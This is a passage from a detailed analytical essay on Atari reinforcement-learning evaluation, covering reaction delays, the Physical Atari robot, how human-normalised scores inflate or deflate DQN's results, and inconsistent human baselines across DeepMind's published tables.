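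Agents can recover some of the loss by predicting, as people do. Firoiu and colleagues tested this on Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast two-player fighting game. An earlier paper, *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), described agents that reacted in 33 ms and named this unrealistic speed as the main criticism of them. Those agents' performance fell sharply with delays of around 6 to 10 frames.

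Firoiu and colleagues gave their new agent a second network that predicted the state of the game when its action would take effect. With a delay of 12 frames, this agent won three games and lost five against a professional ranked 41st in the world. A version without prediction lost all six. With a 14-frame delay, the predicting agent won two and lost five. These are small samples, but they show that an agent with roughly human reaction times could compete with a strong player.

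The same approach works on Atari. Derman and colleagues used the emulator to look ahead, which gave their agent a much better forecast than a person could make. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) replaced the emulator with a model that the agent learned from its own play. This agent scored significantly higher than a version of it that ignored the delay, even when the length of the delay varied at random.

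### A robot at the joystick

A delay in software leaves out the physical work of seeing a screen and moving a joystick. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, built it from parts costing less than $1,000. One device runs the Arcade Learning Environment without pausing for the agent and shows the game on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer chooses the actions, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick and presses its button. The device also displays markers around the game picture, which the agent uses to locate the game screen and detect whether it has just gained or lost points.

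Javed and colleagues measured the robot's response time by displaying a marker for a joystick action and timing how long the robot took to carry it out. The response time averaged roughly 165 ms, or 10 frames. They describe this as comparable to human reaction times, although it is well below the 250 to 300 ms that Zhang and colleagues give. It excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action. The agent chose a new action on every other image from a camera running at 30 images a second, so it made 15 decisions a second, the same as DQN.

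The agent learned six games from scratch: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the researchers repeated each game four or five times, for about 145 hours in total. The agent improved on every game without human intervention, and results were similar from run to run. Five and a half hours is nearly three times the 2015 tester's practice but less than 1% of DQN's 926 hours.

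In another experiment, the agents learned for six hours and then played with either the same robot or a second one of identical design. They did worse with the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Small differences between the two machines were apparently enough to spoil the timing. In two of the games, the agents continued learning on the second robot, and their play improved. An agent in the emulator never has this problem, because its joystick responds the same way every time.

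*Physical Atari* shows that a program can learn these games with a delay and imperfect controls. It does not show how much the delay lowers the score, because Javed and colleagues did not run the same agent without one. They also report average reward per time step, counting each gain as +1 and each loss as −1, so their results cannot be compared directly with the tester's scores. A useful control would train the agent in the ordinary emulator twice, once with no delay and once with a queue that holds each action back for 165 ms.

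The slides for Carmack's 2025 talk on the project, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, recommend adding such a queue to simulated games. They report that the best agents from simulation perform poorly with added delay, but give no scores. Robotics researchers are still working on the same problem. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) studied robots whose controllers take time to respond, and found that agents did best when they knew both what had happened and which actions the robot had taken while they were calculating.

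## What the human-normalised score does with DQN's results

DQN's human-normalised scores range from 0% in Montezuma's Revenge to 2,539% in Video Pinball. The table sorts all 49 games using the percentages that Nair and colleagues reprinted, along with the raw scores used to calculate them.

| DQN's score | Number of games | Games |
|---|---:|---|
| 1,000% or more | 3 | Video Pinball 2,539, Boxing 1,707, Breakout 1,327 |
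| 200 to 999% | 11 | Star Gunner 598, Robotank 509, Atlantis 452, Crazy Climber 419, Gopher 400, Demon Attack 294, Name This Game 278, Krull 277, Assault 246, Road Runner 233, Kangaroo 224 |
| 100 to 199% | 9 | Tennis 149, James Bond 145, Pong 132, Space Invaders 121, Beam Rider 120, Tutankham 112, Kung-Fu Master 102, Freeway 102, Time Pilot 101 |
| 75 to 99% | 6 | Enduro 97, Fishing Derby 94, Up 'n Down 93, Ice Hockey 79, Q\*bert 78, H.E.R.O. 77 |
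| 50 to 74% | 8 | Asterix 70, Battle Zone 68, Wizard of Wor 67, Chopper Command 65, Centipede 63, Bank Heist 58, River Raid 57, Zaxxon 54 |
| 25 to 49% | 4 | Amidar 44, Alien 43, Venture 32, Seaquest 26 |
| Below 25% | 8 | Double Dunk 16, Bowling 15, Ms. Pac-Man 13, Asteroids 7, Frostbite 6, Gravitar 5, Private Eye 2.5, Montezuma's Revenge 0 |

A recount confirms that DQN reached the 75% threshold in 29 games. It reached 100% in 23, so the tester had the higher average in the other 26. Raising the threshold to 80% would reduce the count of 29 to 26, because Ice Hockey, Q\*bert and H.E.R.O. would no longer qualify, and lowering it to 65% would increase the count to 32. Some of DQN's wins are practically ties. In Time Pilot, for example, it averaged 5,947 points and the tester 5,925.

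The mean of the 49 percentages is 241%, which would make DQN more than twice as good as the tester, but the median is 93.5%, which would make it slightly worse. Most of the difference between the mean and the median comes from three games.

### When the tester barely beats random play

The human-normalised score divides by the gap between the tester's score and the random-play score, so when that gap is small, a modest number of points becomes a large percentage. The raw scores for ten of the games show how much the gap varies.

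| Game | Random play | The 2015 tester | DQN | DQN, normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −1.6 | 149% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 102% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 328.3 | 6% |
| Gravitar | 173.0 | 2,672.0 | 306.7 | 5% |
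| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

For Breakout, the calculation is:

100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 = 1,327%

In Breakout, the tester scored only 30.1 points more than random play, so each percentage point of the normalised score is worth about 0.3 game points, less than a single brick. In Private Eye, a percentage point is worth 695 game points. DQN played Breakout far better than the tester, with 12.6 times the raw score, but the tester's average was low for a person. On the same scale, the Atari-HEAD players' average in the slowed-down game would be 1,455%.

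In Video Pinball, DQN's raw score was only about 2.5 times the tester's. The percentage is so large because the tester scored just 1,041 points more than the 16,257 that a player gets by pressing buttons at random. This makes the normalised score very sensitive to the tester's average. If the tester had scored 5% less, DQN's normalised score would be about 15,000%, and the mean over all 49 games would rise from 241% to 496%. If the tester had scored 5% more, DQN would be at 1,387% and the mean at 218%. The tester's average comes from only about 20 games, so an error of 5% is quite possible.

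DQN's mean human-normalised score across 49 games is 241%. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout account for 47% of the sum of the scores, and the mean for the other 46 games is 136%.

### Why equal percentages do not mean equal skill

Some games have a maximum score, which limits the percentage an agent can reach. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a perfect result is a 21-point win:

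100 × (21 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 139%

DQN's 132% in Pong is therefore close to perfect play, but it adds less than a tenth as much to the mean as its Boxing score does. In Freeway, even 38 points, the human world record that later Atari studies use, would be only 128%. A game's maximum score keeps the percentage this low only when the tester scored fairly close to it. Boxing stops at 100 punches, but the tester averaged only 4.3, so a perfect score would be 2,379%.

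An agent can also pass the human-level threshold while losing. In Tennis, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and DQN averaged −1.6, which counts as 149% because the tester lost by more. In Ice Hockey, DQN lost by an average of 1.6 goals and the tester won by 0.9, yet DQN's 79% is above the threshold. The median of 93.5% comes from Fishing Derby, also played against a computer opponent, where the tester won by an average of 5.5 points and DQN lost by 0.8.

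Even in a game with no maximum score, a player with twice the points is not necessarily twice as skilled. Suppose a game consists of waves of enemies, each worth the same number of points, and ends the first time the player fails. A player with an 80% chance of surviving each wave completes four waves on average. At 90% the average is nine, and at 95% it is 19. The 95% player would therefore score 475% relative to the 80% player, although both would survive most individual waves. A small improvement in reliability raises the percentage a lot in this kind of game, but only a little in Freeway, where the player has a fixed time to cross the road as often as possible.

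Players can also score points without pursuing a game's main objective. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kangaroo and Seaquest for 200 million frames and measured which tasks they learned. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo. Agents trained only on the score concentrated on fighting off threats, while those with a separate reward for each skill also learned to move up and collect fruit. In Seaquest, the score-trained agents mainly shot enemies. These agents used newer learning methods than DQN and received the positions of objects instead of the screen image, so their behaviour does not show how DQN played. It is still a good reason not to read DQN's 224% in Kangaroo as evidence that it completed the rescue more than twice as often as the tester.

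### The games DQN failed to learn

The low percentages are easier to interpret than the high ones. In Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, the tester scored far above random play, so small errors in the human or random averages barely change DQN's percentage. If the tester had scored 5% less in Private Eye, DQN's normalised score would be 2.7% instead of 2.5%.

DQN and random play both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The player earns no points until they reach a key, which requires climbing down ladders, jumping across gaps and avoiding a rolling skull. An agent that explores by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so DQN had no rewards to learn from.

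DQN's treatment of rewards probably hurt it in other games. Training counted every gain as +1, so in Ms. Pac-Man a 10-point dot was worth as much to the agent as a ghost worth 200 points or more. The test counted the real points, and DQN averaged 2,311 to the human tester's 15,693. DQN also gave a reward ten seconds away only about 22% of the weight of an immediate one, which discourages long-term planning.

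Several of these games stayed difficult for more than a decade. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* tested its agent, Wayfarer, on ten games that require either hard exploration or connecting an action with a reward that comes much later. Wayfarer learns skills that last for many decisions, such as crossing a room, and can choose a whole skill instead of a single joystick movement. It achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from one game at a time, with the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

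### What the random player changes

The random player that sets the zero point of the scale chose an action ten times a second. Mnih and colleagues picked this rate partly to avoid misleading random scores in a few games. Using a random player that chose an action on every frame instead changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% only in Boxing, Breakout, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Krull and Robotank.

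DQN scored at least 277% in each of these six games, and this is no coincidence. The random score appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula. If an agent and the tester have the same raw score, the result is 100% whatever the random player does. The further ahead the agent is, the more a change in the random score matters, especially when the gap between the tester and random play is small. In Boxing, one extra point for the random player would have this effect:

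100 × (71.8 − 1.1) / (4.3 − 1.1) = 2,209%

A better random player would raise DQN's score from 1,707% to 2,209%. The choice of random player can therefore noticeably change the mean, but it has almost no effect on the number of games in which DQN beat the tester.

The formula stops working if the human scores less than random play. This happened in Video Pinball when Nair and colleagues started the test games from positions in a human's game. Random play averaged 20,452 points, the human expert 15,641, DQN 20,228 and Gorila, their distributed version of DQN, 112,093. The gap between human and random play is then −4,811, and the formula gives:

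DQN: 100 × (20,228 − 20,452) / (−4,811) = +4.7%

Gorila: 100 × (112,093 − 20,452) / (−4,811) = −1,905%

Gorila had seven times the expert's score and got a large negative percentage, while DQN, which did slightly worse than random play, got a positive one. Nair and colleagues reversed both signs in their results table, which puts the two agents in the right order but places the human expert at −100%. They left the game out of their chart of human-normalised scores and explained why. Leaving it out was sensible, because a player who does worse than random play can't be used to define 100%.

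### One number for 49 games

Researchers usually want a single figure for the whole set of games, which they can calculate in several ways. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticised both the mean and the median. A few extreme games can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if the agent scores zero in almost half the games. DQN's median would still be 93.5% if it had scored nothing in the 24 games below Fishing Derby.

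Agarwal and colleagues recommended two alternatives. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the results. The optimality gap is how far an agent falls short of 100% on average, counting any score above 100% as 100%. If no score is negative, it equals 100% minus the mean of these capped scores.

The table shows the results of these methods for DQN's 49 percentages and for Gorila's on the same games, both with no-op starts. Each game has one percentage, so the IQM here is the mean of the middle 25 after dropping the 12 lowest and 12 highest.

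| Summary | DQN | Gorila |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 241.2% | 495.2% |
| Mean without Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout | 135.8% | 154.4% |
| Mean with scores capped at 200% | 104.4% | 111.9% |
| Interquartile mean | 102.5% | 115.1% |
| Median | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Mean with scores capped at 100% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Games at 75% or more | 29 | 31 |
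| Games at 100% or more | 23 | 24 |

Gorila leads DQN in every row, but the size of its lead varies widely. Its mean score is twice DQN's, while its median and its mean capped at 100% are only 3 to 4% higher. Gorila scored 13,577% in Video Pinball, and that game alone accounts for 225 of the 254 percentage points between the two means.

DQN's summary figures fall on both sides of 100%, so whether it looks better or worse than the tester also depends on the method. The IQM is just above 100%, but it leaves out all 12 games in which DQN got less than halfway to the tester's score, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The capped mean includes these failures and stops high scores in other games from offsetting them. For a claim about human-level play across a set of games, DQN's capped mean of 72% is the most informative single number, preferably alongside the count of 23 games out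 of 49. The capped mean is less useful for comparing agents that are above 100% almost everywhere, because gains beyond 100% do not raise it.

### How much the numbers would change in a second experiment

DeepMind's results come from one trained network per game. The 30 test episodes show how much that network's score varied from one episode to the next, but not how a second network would have done after the same training. The starting weights and early exploration are random, so a second training run could end up noticeably better or worse.

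Agarwal and colleagues measured this on the Atari 100k benchmark, where training is short enough to repeat many times. They trained five learning methods 100 times on each of the 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples of runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs would have reported. The medians varied so much that a reliable estimate needed 50 to 100 runs, while published papers usually had three to five. The method DER appeared to be better than OTR, although its published median was lower.

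Small samples also biased the median. For a method called SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median of 100 runs by 3 percentage points. SPR's average advantage over one of its rivals was only 8 points. The IQM needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement because it averages the middle half of all the scores, whereas the median depends on one or two games.

Five runs of the full benchmark on more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure. They resample each game's existing runs thousands of times, recalculate the summary score each time, and report the interval containing 95% of the results. With five runs per game at 200 million frames, the intervals for DQN and C51, a later method that researchers had considered substantially better, overlapped considerably.

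Nobody can calculate such an interval for the 2015 results, because there is only one run per game. Games with very high or very low percentages would almost certainly have them again if the experiment were repeated. The count of 29 games above the threshold is less certain, because three of them are above it by less than five points.

### Giving some games more weight than others

All the summaries so far depend on which games are in the set. If a benchmark contains ten shooters that require much the same skill, an agent with that skill gets credit for it ten times. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which does not depend on how often a skill is repeated.

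Balduzzi and colleagues treat the evaluation as a contest between two imaginary players. One chooses a mixture of agents to get the highest possible score, and the other chooses a mixture of games to keep that score as low as possible. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on, and it determines how much weight each game receives. To make the games comparable, they first rescale each game's scores from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, so the gap between human and random play no longer matters.

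This can change a result. Suppose, for example, that a program and a person play ten games. In nine of them the program scores 1 and the person 0, and in the tenth the program scores 0.2 and the person 1. A plain average gives the program 0.92 and the person 0.10. At the equilibrium, the nine similar games share 44% of the weight and the tenth has 56%, so both players average 0.56. Adding 90 more games like the first nine would not change these equilibrium averages.

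Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 54 Atari games and 20 players, including DQN, several later agents and a human. The human tied for first place with the best agents. They concluded that agents appeared to beat people on this benchmark because more of its games suited agents, and suggested that no agent had yet achieved better-than-human performance.

This conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Every player with a share in the equilibrium mixture automatically ties for first place, as the person does in the example after losing nine games out of ten. The tie doesn't show that the human and the best agents were equally good overall, though it does show that no agent beat the human in every game, since a player who loses to the same opponent in every game would have no share in the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which agents are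 in the comparison, and that a researcher may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) found that Nash averaging can discard nearly all the data. When they applied it to eight agents on 54 games, only four games received any weight. When they added a human and a random player, the human again tied for first, this time with three agents. The weights were now 40% for Montezuma's Revenge, 39% for Breakout, 17% for Gopher and 3% for Asterix. Of these, only Breakout had received weight in the first calculation. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also found that Nash averaging did poorly at recovering the overall ranking of eight players on 57 Atari games. On fifteen of those games, the players' ranking was very different from the overall one, so putting most of the weight on a few games can easily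 give an unrepresentative result.

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each game as a voter that ranks the players by score. This requires neither human-normalised scores nor a random player, and every game counts equally. Under this method, the human's rank depended on the voting rule, while Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, beat each of the other players in a majority of games. The 2015 tester outscored DQN in 26 of the 49 games, so the tester would win a vote between the two. However, voting ignores the size of a win, so DQN's 22-point lead in Time Pilot counts as much as its complete failure in Montezuma's Revenge.

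### Averages that favour what agents are good at

The problem with the mean persisted in later research. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that learn a model of a game and practise inside it. Several averaged around 100% on Atari 100k, which their developers could describe as human-level, but they beat the human score in only 8 to 11 of the 26 games.

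Lim and colleagues averaged the results of four such agents on each game and divided the games into 13 that suited agents and 13 that suited people, with the boundary at 75%. The agents did best in Boxing, Krull and Crazy Climber, where DQN had also scored far above the tester. They did worst in Seaquest and Private Eye and scored about 20% in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, all games in which DQN had done badly. DIAMOND had the highest overall mean, 146%, but it scored 21 times as much on the games that suited agents as on the others, where it did worse than the other agents compared.

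They propose averaging each group separately and then taking the harmonic mean of the two results:

balanced score = 2 × A × H / (A + H)

The balanced score is the harmonic mean of A, the mean for games that suit agents, and H, the mean for games that suit humans, so it stays low if either is low. DIAMOND's overall mean and the 21-fold gap between its groups imply group means of roughly 279% and 13%, which give a balanced score of about 25%. Dividing DQN's 49 results at the same 75% boundary gives group means of 383% and 36% and a balanced score of 65%. Part of DQN's gap is automatic, because its games are grouped by its own results.

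Lim and colleagues also object to the recommendations from Agarwal's group. The IQM is meant to remove unusual runs, but on Atari 100k it mostly removes the same entire games every time, so researchers have little incentive to improve on the hardest ones. The optimality gap does not count progress above 100%. Both criticisms are fair, but the balanced score also has a weakness. Its groups depend on how four agents performed, and a different four could have put games near the boundary, such as Freeway at 75% and Up 'n Down at 78%, in different groups. Lim and colleagues also introduced a new agent in the same paper, and it came first on their own measure.

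## Which human players the scores are measured against

Papers that report human-normalised scores do not all use the same human scores. DeepMind alone has published three sets of averages for these games, and other researchers have since recorded more players. In some games, DQN counts as better than a person under one set of scores and worse under another.

### DeepMind's three sets of averages

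Mnih and colleagues published the original set of human scores, which are the 2015 tester's averages. Nair and colleagues added a set for human starts, which are test games that begin from a position in a human's game. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a variant of DQN that estimates the value of a situation separately from the benefit of each action. It also provided a set of human averages for no-op starts, called the dueling table here, which covers 57 games, including the original 49.

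| Game | 2015 tester | Dueling table | Human-start table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asteroids | 13,156.7 | 47,388.7 | 36,517.3 |
| Seaquest | 20,181.8 | 42,054.7 | 40,425.8 |
| Beam Rider | 5,774.7 | 16,926.5 | 14,961.0 |
| Name This Game | 4,076.2 | 8,049.0 | 6,796.0 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 860.5 | 740.2 |
| Alien | 6,875.4 | 7,127.7 | 6,371.3 |
| Zaxxon | 9,173.3 | 9,173.3 | 8,443.0 |
| Assault | 1,496.4 | 742.0 | 628.9 |
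| Demon Attack | 3,401.3 | 1,971.0 | 3,442.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693.4 | 6,951.6 | 15,375.0 |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 5.1 |

Across the original 49 games, the dueling table's human average is the same as the 2015 tester's in 16, higher in 23 and lower in 10. The averages for random play are identical in all 49, so only the 100% mark moved. The dueling table must reuse at least some of the original tester's results, because 16 averages would not match almost exactly if DeepMind had started again with a new player.

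Wang and colleagues do not explain the changes, but a longer time limit probably accounts for most of the increases. This is clearest in Enduro, where the 2015 tester averaged 309.6 in five minutes of game time, the Atari-HEAD players 336.4 and DQN 301.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports a five-minute average of 319.5 for Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate future rewards. Five minutes of good play therefore seems to be worth a little over 300 points. The dueling table gives 860.5 for the human, 729.0 for DQN and 1,211.8 for Double DQN, all of which would take more than five minutes to reach.

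The human-start table supports the same conclusion. Its test games could last 30 minutes, including the part before the starting position. Its human averages are lower than the dueling table's in 40 of the 49 games, usually by 5 to 25%. One would expect this if both tables came from the same long games and the human-start table left out the points scored before the starting position.

The higher human averages probably come from the same tester playing for longer, but extra time cannot explain why the average in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 15,693 to 6,952, because a longer game does not take points away. In Fishing Derby, the average fell from a 5.5-point win to a 38.7-point loss. In seven of the ten games with lower averages, including these two and Demon Attack, the human-start average is higher than the dueling table's and close to the 2015 tester's. The decreases remain unexplained, though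 DeepMind may have had someone play these games again, averaged a different selection of recordings or made a copying error.

### Papers that credit the wrong source

Some later papers attribute the dueling table's human scores to the 2015 *Nature* paper by Mnih and colleagues. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) credit Mnih and colleagues with human scores of 7,127.7 in Alien and 6,951.6 in Ms. Pac-Man, but both numbers are from the dueling table. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who state that their human scores are the ones Mnih and colleagues used, list 6,875.4 for Alien and 15,693.4 for Ms. Pac-Man, as do Nair and colleagues.

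The mistake is easy to make because researchers can copy the later values without opening either paper. Lu and colleagues note that DeepMind distributes them with DQN Zoo, a collection of its Atari software. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the same set to the 2020 paper on Agent57 instead. Zhang and colleagues compare their Atari-HEAD players with a column of scores from Wang's group that mixes two kinds of test. The Alien score comes from no-op starts, while the Ms. Pac-Man and Demon Attack scores come from human starts.

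Using the wrong set of human scores can noticeably change a result. Lu and colleagues compared agents that learn a simulation of a game with new agents trained entirely inside that simulation. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent trained inside DreamerV3's simulation scored 2,534.5 points less than DreamerV3 itself, a loss of 38 percentage points on the dueling table's scale but 16 on the 2015 tester's. A reader can usually identify the set from the human score in Alien, which is 6,875.4 for the 2015 tester, 7,127.7 in the dueling table and 6,371.3 in the human-start table.

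### DQN's results against other people

Recalculating DQN's percentages requires reliable raw scores. Nair and colleagues and van Hasselt and colleagues both reprint DQN's 2015 scores, and apart from rounding they agree in every game except Tennis, where van Hasselt and colleagues give −2.47 instead of −1.6. Using −2.47 would lower DQN's Tennis result from 149% to 143%.

Name This Game, an underwater shooter, changes the most among the games DQN appeared to have mastered:

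2015 tester: 100 × (7,256.7 − 2,292.3) / (4,076.2 − 2,292.3) = 278%

Dueling table: 100 × (7,256.7 − 2,292.3) / (8,049.0 − 2,292.3) = 86%

The table below repeats this for 12 games. Its third column of percentages uses the DQN scores that Wang and colleagues published with their human averages, and the last uses the Atari-HEAD players' average scores in the slowed-down games.

| Game | 2015 tester | Dueling table, 2015 DQN scores | Dueling table, its own DQN scores | Atari-HEAD players, 2015 DQN scores |
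|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,387% | 1,335% | 91% |
| Demon Attack | 294% | 526% | 660% | 138% |
| Name This Game | 278% | 86% | 103% | 92% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 233% | 505% | 23% |
| Space Invaders | 121% | 120% | 102% | 54% |
| Freeway | 102% | 102% | 104% | 97% |
| Enduro | 97% | 35% | 85% | 90% |
| H.E.R.O. | 77% | 64% | 65% | 32% |
| River Raid | 57% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
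| Alien | 43% | 41% | 20% | 10% |
| Seaquest | 26% | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13% | 30% | 42% | 7% |

The 35% in Enduro is misleading because it compares DQN's score after at most five minutes with a human score that almost certainly took longer to reach. With the DQN score from Wang's group, the result is 85%, much closer to the original 97%. Name This Game similarly goes back up from 86% to 103%. Replacement human scores should therefore be compared with agent scores from tests of the same length.

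The two sets of DQN scores differ in more than the time limit. DQN's average score in Alien fell from 3,069.3 to 1,620.0, which a longer limit cannot explain. Wang and colleagues may have trained DQN again, in which case some of the changes are due to chance variation between training runs.

Over all 49 games, the choice between DeepMind's two no-op tables matters much less:

| Summary of DQN's results | 2015 tester | Dueling table, 2015 DQN scores | Dueling table, its own DQN scores |
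|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 93.5% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Mean with scores capped at 100% | 72.0% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Games at 75% or more | 29 | 26 | 29 |
| Games at 100% or more | 23 | 22 | 22 |

DQN reaches the 75% threshold in 29 games with either matched pair of scores, but three of the games differ. Changing the table removes Beam Rider, H.E.R.O. and Tutankham and adds Battle Zone, Chopper Command and Double Dunk. The 2015 paper's broad finding, that DQN was near or above the tester in somewhat more than half the games, therefore holds with either table.

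The uncapped mean is less reliable because Wang and colleagues treated Video Pinball differently from the other games. They list DQN at 1,113.7%, which is its raw score divided by the human's, without subtracting the score for random play. The usual formula gives:

100 × (196,760.4 − 16,256.9) / (17,667.9 − 16,256.9) = 12,793%

They may have made this exception because the human scored less than random play in the human-start version of the game. The exception keeps one game from dominating the average, but their mean of 227.9% for DQN over 57 games therefore does not follow the standard formula, which would give 433%.

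### Stronger players in the slowed-down games

Using the Atari-HEAD players as the human baseline changes DQN's relative performance far more than using the dueling table does. Eighteen games have both an Atari-HEAD average and a 2015 tester average. DQN outscored the tester in six of these games but outscored the Atari-HEAD players only in Demon Attack. It reached 75% of the human level in eight games when measured against the tester and in five when measured against the Atari-HEAD players.

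These players had extra time to think and experience with the games, so their averages do not represent ordinary live play. They show what people can do when reaction speed matters less. Compared with these averages, DQN loses its large lead in Breakout and falls even further behind in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest.

### Average scores and best scores

Other human data needs more caution because researchers often publish a player's best game instead of an average. Zhang and colleagues collected such figures from two studies in which people played at the normal 60 frames a second. The Atari Grand Challenge recruited players of varying skill online, and a 2018 study by Hester and others recorded human games as demonstrations for a learning program.

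| Game | 2015 tester, average | Atari-HEAD, average | Atari-HEAD, best | Grand Challenge, best | Hester and others, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 31.8 | 439.7 | 554 | – | 79 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 336.4 | 392 | – | 803 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 38,715 | 46,000 | 27,900 | 34,900 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 28,031 | 36,061 | 29,311 | 55,021 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 52,774 | 64,710 | – | 101,120 |
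| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 3,527 | 5,130 | 3,355 | – |

A player's best score depends on both their skill and how many games they play. Suppose a player's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The best of five games will typically be 35% above the average, the best of 20 will be 56% above it and the best of 100 will be 75% above it. In the Atari-HEAD data, the best 15-minute score was 6% to 60% above the average, depending on the game, with a median of about 25%.

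Putting the Grand Challenge's best Space Invaders score into the formula would give DQN 57%. This would compare DQN's typical game with the luckiest game from a large crowd, so it would not mean that DQN played worse than most of those people.

Comparing an agent's average with a human's best score is informative when the agent's average is higher. DQN averaged 401 in Breakout, five times the best score of 79 among Hester's demonstrators, so its lead over these live players did not depend on DeepMind having chosen a weak tester. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored nothing, so its normalised score is 0% whichever human is used as the reference.

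### What a sound human baseline needs

A baseline should include several players, because one person's average can be far from the group's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Compared to Human Performance in Playing Video Games* (Markovska and Šoberl, 2022) reports an experiment in which 18 students, all beginners who had not practised, played three games of Pong each. They lost all 54 games, whereas the 2015 tester won by an average of 9.3 points.

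Markovska and Šoberl rated each game by how quickly the player won or lost each point, so that a player who held out for longer got a better rating. The mean rating was −8.03, and the 18 players' individual averages had a standard deviation of 2.84. A baseline taken from one of these students would therefore typically be off by about 2.84, or 35% of the mean. With 18 players, the typical error falls to:

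2.84 / √18 = 0.67

This is 8% of the mean. The calculation covers only differences among beginners at one university, and a group with mixed experience would probably vary more. The same calculation is impossible for the single 2015 tester.

Researchers also need to record how much experience each player has before and during the study. The students' mean rating improved from −10.1 in their first game to −7.9 in the second and −6.1 in the third. Markovska and Šoberl think the players spent the first game getting used to the keyboard controls, which replaced the original Atari controller. A baseline from the first game alone would have been considerably lower than one from the third. Reporting scores by hour of practice would avoid choosing one point on the learning curve and let readers compare an agent with people who had played for the same time.

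Motivation can also affect human scores. Markovska and Šoberl stopped after three games because the students were getting bored. A bored player may stop trying well before reaching their limit, especially in a long game, so a study should report how much players were paid and whether higher scores earned them more. Besides the participant details listed in the STREAM standard, an Atari study should report the controls, game speed and time limit. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), for example, lets agents play for up to 30 minutes in each test game, so a fair human average for comparison would come from games with the same time limit.

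### The case for keeping the old scores

The best reason to keep the existing human scores is that they let researchers compare new agents with old ones. If every paper recruited its own players, a newer agent's human-normalised score could be higher because the agent was better or because the players were worse. Using the same human scores removes that ambiguity, even if they were never a very good measure of human ability.

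New data would also take a long time to collect. The 2015 tester spent up to 3 hours and 40 minutes on each game, including practice. Putting 18 people through the same schedule on all 57 games would take about 3,760 hours of play. Five people on the 26 games of Atari 100k would need about 480 hours.

In a single game, the choice of human cannot change which of two agents did better. If agents A and B play the same game, the difference between their normalised scores is:

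100 × (A's score − B's score) / (human score − random score)

In a single game, the agent with more points also has the higher normalised score, as long as the human scores more than random play. But the human score determines how much that game counts in an average over several games, so it can reverse a ranking. This can happen with Assault and Boxing, where DQN scored 3,358.6 and 71.8, while Gorila, its distributed version, scored 1,450.4 and 94.9.

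| Mean of Assault and Boxing | DQN | Gorila |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the 2015 tester's scores | 977% | 1,177% |
| With the dueling table's human scores | 601% | 513% |

Gorila has a higher mean than DQN with the 2015 tester's scores but a lower one with the dueling table's, although neither agent's play has changed. A fixed reference therefore helps only if everyone uses the same one, and the confusion over DeepMind's tables shows that researchers have not always done so.

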